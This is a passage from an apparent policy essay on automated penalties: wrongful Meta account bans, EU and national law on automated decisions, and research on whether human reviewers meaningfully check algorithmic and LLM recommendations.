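*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's software was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that people could often appeal only to more AI. The Oversight Board had heard similar complaints that year when it invited comments on its first case about a banned account and received more than 750 that met its conditions. Many commenters said Meta had banned them for posting child sexual exploitation when they had never posted anything like it. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Some had opened a second account to pay for customer support and still got no useful help.

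These commenters chose to write in, and outsiders can't check most of their stories, so the complaints can't establish how common wrongful bans are. They do show that people can lose friends and customers over a mistake, and that some people's mental health can suffer. Accusing someone of child abuse also blames them severely, and here a program may have done so without anyone judging the person guilty.

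Even when a company admits a mistake, people may not believe its explanation. In October 2026 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for removing content linked to the "No Kings" movement, which opposes US President Donald Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company blamed technical glitches, while critics suspected suppression. Without access to Meta's records, users and the public cannot tell whether the cause was a faulty classifier or a political decision.

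### A ban that the Oversight Board upheld

The Oversight Board decided its first account case, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), in June 2026. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, mainly because two posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board upheld the ban because it considered the posts credible threats to shoot her, but found serious faults in how Meta had handled the account.

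Meta didn't review either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. By then it had penalised the account ten times for other violations, including seven penalties of 30 days. But those penalties only stopped the account from broadcasting live, and the offending posts weren't live broadcasts. The next penalty was a permanent ban, because Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The schedule was nominally graduated, but it went from penalties the user could easily ignore to the loss of the whole account. The Board suggested a period in which the user could read but not post.

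Meta's rules also contradicted each other. A 30-day block on posting could follow five strikes according to one page and ten according to another. An LLM could find such errors in minutes, which would be a much safer use of AI than letting it decide on bans.

The Board wants platforms to let people explain their appeals in writing, and to prioritize human review in difficult cases, especially where one violation is enough for a ban. It also objects to appeals that just repeat the same automated process. If the software misclassified a photo of a child at the beach, it will probably do so again, and the appeal will not have given the user a real second check.

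Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues wrote *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* as members of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety. They want a person to review every permanent ban of an established account run by a human. They exempt other accounts because one person with a script can create hundreds a second. This makes sense for spam, but someone still has to decide which accounts belong to people.

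Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. In December 2026 it announced a second case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026). This time a human reviewer found the violation, a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders on an account that had posted nothing else. The Board will consider when a name or picture alone justifies a ban, a question that would arise whether a person or a program applied the rule.

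### When platforms enforce less

A platform can reduce mistaken penalties by removing less, but then more abuse stays up. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme, starting in the United States. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and stopped searching automatically for less serious violations, acting on them only after a user reported them. Meta estimated at the time that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), Meta thought it might have unnecessarily suppressed political commentary that many users would find acceptable.

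In its report on the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These figures suggest a trade-off in which far fewer people had content wrongly removed but abuse increased slightly.

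That may be too favourable. The figures come from the company, and posts that the looser rules now allow don't count as violations, however much they hurt the people they target. The average effect can also be small even if the effect on a few groups is large. And Meta kept automatic detection for the most serious violations, such as child sexual exploitation, where a single error can lead to someone losing their account. So mistaken removals could have fallen overall even if the wrongful bans that people reported the following year were real.

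Better evidence on weak enforcement comes from Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in late 2022. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and violent ones were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest. Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the people who posted hate speech, so its written penalties hardly affected most offenders.

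Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether software could do the job alone. At every threshold, the classifiers either missed much of the hate speech or flagged a lot of harmless speech, often because they mistook rude tweets for hateful ones. GPT-5.1 had the same problem. Newer LLMs may do better, but the human labellers agreed only moderately with each other, so there is no perfect standard to measure them against.

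The software was much better at choosing which tweets people should check. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so 10,000 tweets would contain 29 hateful ones, and reviewers who read the 320 with the highest scores would find about 15 of them. Around 95% of the tweets they read would not be hateful, so these scores, like those used in welfare, could not justify automatic penalties.

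In the researchers' simulation, the moderators Twitter reported employing could have prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English tweets would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. These estimates assume that reviewers decide correctly and that users' early likes and replies are a fair measure of exposure, but they suggest that a platform could prevent widespread abuse without automatic penalties by paying more moderators.

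Victims may want responses that are not on a platform's penalty schedule. Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2020) surveyed 573 Americans about responses to online harassment. Participants favoured bans, removals and apologies but disliked mediation, and preferences differed between groups. An AI system that optimises only the size and timing of penalties such as strikes will not propose an apology.

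### Rights under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, regulates how they impose penalties. It gives users three main protections:

- A statement of reasons. The platform must tell the user what it has restricted, which rule it relied on and whether it used automation. This applies to demoting a post as well as removing it, so secret demotion for breaking a rule is generally illegal.
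- An internal complaint. Users can complain free of charge for at least six months, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone.
- Outside dispute settlement. Users can take the case to an independent body that a national regulator has certified.

The third right is weaker than it sounds because the outside body's decisions don't bind the platform, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society explains in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*.

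*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. These reversals are a good reason to require an appeal process. The error rate across all decisions could be lower than 30%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, or higher, because many people with a good case never appeal, as Michigan's unemployment agency discovered.

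Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that in the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. Companies therefore almost always penalise people under rules they wrote themselves, and the DSA mainly improves the procedure for enforcing those rules. A user can win an appeal by showing that a post didn't break a rule, but will find it much harder to win by arguing that the rule is bad.

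Outside bodies have handled far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe accounts for the largest share of their published results. It overturned more than three-quarters of the platform decisions in its first 1,500 rulings, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, but many users won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that such default decisions were still common in the year to March 2026. Account suspensions, the penalty that most needs independent review, are among the hardest to review because the Centre often can't get the material it needs, so it wants platforms to make it possible for users to challenge them.

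In November 2026 the European Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding. Within four months, Meta must let EU users who appeal the removal or demotion of a post explain themselves in a text box and attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). This gives users the voice that procedural justice requires, provided that whoever decides the appeal considers their explanation. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, points out that the change does not solve the problem of unjustified account bans.

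### Users can leave, claimants can't

A platform has more freedom to exclude people than a state does. A gardening forum may ban someone who keeps posting about football, and that person can go elsewhere. People who claim state benefits can't go elsewhere, so a benefits office needs stronger reasons for a penalty and has to leave them enough to live on.

For many users, though, leaving a large platform isn't a practical option. The man who threatened the journalist kept posting on other companies' platforms, but to a much smaller audience, which was a good outcome in his case. But a baker who gets most of her orders through Instagram may suffer more from a wrongful ban than a claimant does from a 5% cut. How much protection someone needs therefore depends more on the size of the loss than on whether a company or a state imposes it.

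Faults in platforms' procedures, such as appeals that go back to the same software, contradictory rules or a missing middle step, do almost the same damage in a benefits office. The evidence that sanctions work on platforms applies less well to the state. Deleting a comment removes the offending act and does its author little harm, while cutting a payment over a late report doesn't undo the lateness and may leave the claimant unable to pay rent. Katsaros and colleagues also warn that state authorities have a kind of legitimacy that private platforms may lack, so people may respond differently to the two even when the procedures are identical.

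Public agencies could more easily borrow the researchers' method. If a benefits office sends a warning to everyone whose risk score passes a threshold, it can compare claimants just above the threshold with those just below. It should count how many in each group report on time and how many stop claiming, because an increase in either would reduce late reports.

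## What the law requires and whether human review works

Several governments have passed laws on automated decisions, and most of these laws rely on the same safeguard, a person who can change the machine's proposed decision. They mainly protect somebody who faces a decision, such as a claimant about to lose 5% of a month's payment. They do much less to regulate how an office sets the 5% figure.

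### Individual decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a benefit cut does. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and safeguards the person's interests. A public benefits office would normally need a law that authorises its automated decisions. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let people reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

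The word "solely" suggests that the rule can be avoided by having an official sign whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores to a benefits office could be making automated decisions even if a caseworker signs each letter.

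In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, a regulator or court must examine them and decide how much the customer may see. A claimant could use this right to learn that a second late report had triggered a 5% cut, but not why the office thinks 5% is fair.

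The EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. For example, a benefits office could not use such a rating to cut someone's housing benefit because they had quarrelled with their neighbours. The ban also applies if the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Unlike most laws on automation, this condition limits how severe a penalty may be, whoever makes the decision.

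The Act classes other systems as high-risk and allows them under conditions. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, several kinds of police software, and systems that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case. The body using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must be able to understand the system's output and override it.

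These conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the delay also covers law enforcement. Until then, a claimant who loses money through a decision made with such a system has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

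### Britain, Australia and the United States

British law has let computers decide benefit claims since 1998, as long as an official is responsible for the computer's operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general rule on automated decisions that Britain inherited from the GDPR. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. So the claimant who reported late from hospital might have more protection than one who misread the deadline, but only if the system used the medical information.

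The British Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. It doesn't specify how much time a reviewer must spend or how much they must know, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The Royal Commission's report on Robodebt led the Australian government to consult in late 2024 on a general legal framework for automated decisions by its agencies. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or helps to make, and what kinds of personal information it uses. Disclosure could have helped Robodebt's victims if it had revealed the income averaging, but not if it had said only that software helps to calculate debts.

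American law is more scattered. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Constitution has required a hearing before a state ends a person's welfare payments, whether or not the state uses a computer. The best-known ruling on algorithms in sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a high risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Loomis could not examine how the program worked. Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence but said judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also required written warnings about the program's weaknesses.

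The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this leaves judges with contradictory instructions. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may only confirm what a judge would have done anyway.

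Later American rules also depend on a human decision-maker. A 2025 Virginia law requires a person to make decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, even if an AI tool has made a recommendation. That year the White House budget office told federal agencies to test and monitor AI systems that significantly affect people's rights, and to provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

### Does any law cover the schedule?

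EU law probably treats the benefits office's five tasks as follows.

| Task | GDPR's rule on automated decisions | AI Act's high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Doesn't apply | Probably don't apply |
| Detecting a breach | Applies if the penalty depends heavily on the result | Apply if the result is used to cut benefits |
| Choosing one person's penalty | Applies if no person really decides | Apply |
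| Setting the general schedule | Doesn't apply | Probably don't apply |
| Carrying the penalty out | Applies to the decision, not to the payment | Don't apply to ordinary payment software |

Article 22 doesn't apply to a general schedule of penalties, because the schedule isn't a decision about a particular person. An LLM that drafts one isn't cutting anyone's benefit either, and its developer probably didn't intend it for that purpose. The ban on social scoring comes closest to applying, because a count of late reports that leads to suspension is something like a score. But the AI Act doesn't cover simple software that only follows rules written by people, and a program that counts late reports and looks up the penalty in a table does little more than that. An LLM could therefore write a very harsh schedule, an official could adopt it, and an old payment program could carry it out, and this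 might not break any law on automated decisions.

One provision of the AI Act may apply to the drafting itself. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If Kingsland had been in the EU, its claim that every ordinance gets human review might have excused it for not disclosing that it used ChatGPT.

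Older laws limit penalty schedules, including those written by AI, though they don't mention AI. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids criminal penalties that are disproportionate to the offence, and the US constitution bans excessive fines. When a US federal agency makes a binding rule, it must usually publish a draft, invite comments and explain its choices, and courts can strike down a rule that has no reasonable explanation. These laws work best against extreme or unexplained penalties, so a 20% cut that should have been 10% could easily survive them.

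### How far a recommendation moves people

For individual decisions, much depends on whether the human reviewer exercises any judgement. Anchoring and automation bias make this doubtful. Anchoring is the tendency to be influenced by a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite available information that it is wrong.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) mentions an experiment on anchoring that the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ran in Germany in 2006. Legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled two dice, rigged to total either 3 or 9, before choosing a sentence. Those who rolled 9 chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled 3 chose about five. Officials could find a figure of 20% in an AI system's proposal harder to ignore than a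 dice roll, because it has at least some claim to be advice.

Whether real judges are as suggestible is another matter. In a Wisconsin county, researchers arranged for a judge to see a risk score and a recommendation in a random selection of bail hearings. The choice was between releasing the arrested person without payment and demanding cash bail. Bail isn't a sanction, because nobody has yet been convicted, but the trial is a rare randomised test of machine advice in a working court. The figures below come from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

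| Judge's decision | Without seeing the recommendation | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The recommendation raised agreement between the judge and the machine by less than six percentage points, because the two would have agreed in most cases anyway. The agreement rate of three in four in the last column therefore doesn't show how often the judge deferred to the machine. Under the SCHUFA ruling, it matters how strongly people draw on a score. To measure that, an office needs both its agreement rate and some cases in which caseworkers decide without seeing the score.

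In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to divert those below a cutoff from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion, and the score's influence seemed to fade over the years.

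A recommendation can also change the personal risk of making a decision. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame if the released person commits a crime. Here that protection encouraged leniency, but if a system recommends a 20% cut, a caseworker who waives it risks being blamed.

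Reviewers of this research disagree about how worried to be. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and see no sign that judges rely on them too much. Green looks at a wider range of people and finds more deference. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

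The two conclusions are compatible if a reviewer's independence depends on the job. Judges are used to disagreeing with the people who advise them, and few have a manager who counts their overrides. A caseworker with 40 files to clear by Friday is less able to disagree, so the evidence on judges probably overstates how well review works in a benefits office.

### When reviewers disagree with the machine

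A reviewer who often overrules the machine is exercising judgement, but may be doing so badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendations. It measured how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again. To separate skill from leniency, it compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants.

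The judges' overrides raised that rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

Better and worse judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often and in similar cases, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk people after an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious crime. In a survey, the better judges said they attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and what a defendant could afford. Offices that ask caseworkers to consider a claimant's circumstances expect them to use discretion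 as the better judges did, but most caseworkers may not.

The results of the Wisconsin trial were more favourable to human judgement. Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who didn't need it. An LLM deciding alone also did worse than the judge. The two studies used different algorithms, places and methods, so there is no general answer to whether a reviewer improves on a machine, and each office has to test this with its own staff and system.

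Overrides can also remove bias or add it. Virginia's risk score rated young people as dangerous, because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by an estimated 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It rose by 4, because judges often spared young defendants despite their scores. But in the courts that used the scores most, the gap between Black and white defendants grew, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

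The scores did not lead to a clear fall in reoffending. Many people think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing, so sparing the young can make sense even though it looks like a mistake if the only aim is to predict crime. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) treat the judges' departures from the scores as a sign that the judges had other aims. They estimate that following the scores strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

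Research on bail has limited application to penalties because researchers can check a bail decision against what the person did next, but, as Thomsen noted about sentences, they have no such test for a penalty. They can therefore show that caseworkers catch a wrong date, or that they treat Black and white claimants differently, but not that they improve the size of a penalty.

### What reviewers need

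Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Some forbid decisions by software alone, others stress an official's freedom to disagree, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green concludes that none of these approaches works reliably, and that they make matters worse by reassuring the public and shifting blame from the leaders who bought a system to the staff who operate it. Automation bias persists even after reviewers are trained and explicitly told to check. Explanations can also make people trust wrong recommendations more.

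Defenders of review can reply that it fails when organisations set it up badly, and that it works if reviewers have enough time and information, the authority to change the outcome, and no reason to fear disagreeing. Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers some support. The county gives staff at its child welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it.

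They could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits, by contrast, were not told why an application had scored highly. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so staff seldom saw an absurd one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite other research which found that time pressure made people rely more on machines, and that having to account for their decisions made them rely on them less.

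A newer trial tested LLM advice on a task much like benefits work. If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can grant a default judgment, which lets the creditor collect without a contest. Staff should first check that the creditor's papers meet legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, found that Los Angeles court staff have about four minutes per case for this. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects that required rejection, but the court had reviewed them without AI and rejected none.

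The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Half the students also saw an LLM's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations they could check against the files.

| | Students alone | Students with the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the date of last payment and the time limit for suing | 78% | 88% |
| Correct on the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% |
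| Seriously defective cases rejected | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Other cases wrongly rejected on those grounds | 18% | 9% |

Across all requirements, the LLM's help raised the students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by about a quarter. The students caught most of the LLM's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone avoided. On six of the seven requirements, students with the LLM were slightly more accurate than the LLM alone, although these differences could be due to chance.

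The students without AI may be the more instructive group. They rejected eight of 11 seriously defective cases, while the court had rejected none of six. But they had a checklist and more than twice as much time, and they knew researchers were studying them, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the extra time and the checklist explain most of the difference, they would be cheap improvements. Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, and spending six more minutes on each would take up to 3,000 hours, about the work of two full-time employees.

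This LLM's explanations may have helped, when others have misled people, because they included quotations. A caseworker who reads "date received: 12 March", with a link to the page, can see in seconds that the form arrived on time, whereas a fluent argument for a 20% cut gives them nothing to check. Quotations help with questions of fact like this one, but they would help less when a caseworker has to decide whether misreading a deadline was a reasonable mistake.

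*From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 responding US federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their work. In the largest trial so far, researchers in Pakistan randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first received an LLM assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology, and the third received only the course. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) estimate that a district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved 6.3% more cases, while appeals fell slightly. The training led judges to use the assistant less for open-ended legal questions, where errors are hard to spot, and more for tasks such as improving a draft.

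That is encouraging about productivity, but a fall in appeals doesn't show that judges caught the assistant's errors, since people often leave wrong decisions unchallenged. Neither trial tested an LLM's ability to propose penalties. Of the four conditions, checkable information has the best support. Authority and freedom from blame plausibly matter, given Albright's findings on incentives, but none of these studies tested whether giving reviewers more authority helps them catch more errors.

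### Reviewing the schedule before it takes effect

Green would move the main check to before an agency starts using an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not start without approval. Green proposes this for algorithms that help decide individual cases, but it fits a penalty schedule even better, because a schedule is short enough for outsiders to read and question.

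Reviewing individual cases and reviewing the schedule of sanctions catch different mistakes. A caseworker who looks at one file can find that the office lost a form, but not that the schedule is too harsh for everyone. A panel can run the schedule on last year's cases to see who would have lost money and how much, but it can't foresee errors in handling later cases, such as lost forms.

Reviewers can also give more time to a penalty schedule than to each individual penalty. If an office imposes 30,000 penalties a year and reviews each for four minutes, it spends 2,000 hours on review without anyone reconsidering the amounts. Ten people could each spend a full week reviewing the schedule in a total of 400 hours, a fifth of that time.

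Green's argument for early review rests mostly on the failures of case review, and there is little direct evidence that early review works better. Amsterdam's trial of its fraud model is a good example of early review, but Kingsland's ordinances show that an approval vote can be as much a formality as a caseworker's signature.

Anchoring is also a danger here, because officials who see the AI system's 20% first will probably settle on a penalty near it. The office could ask three officials to write down their own penalty for a third late report before they open the draft. If they write 2%, 5% and 5%, the system's 20% needs a very good explanation.

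The office can also test its case review in advance, which would meet Green's demand for evidence. It could plant 50 wrong proposals among 500 real ones, including penalties for people who reported on time, and count how many the caseworkers stop before any letter goes out. If they stop 45, the office has some reason to rely on them, but if they stop only 10, they need more time or better information before the system can safely propose penalties to them.
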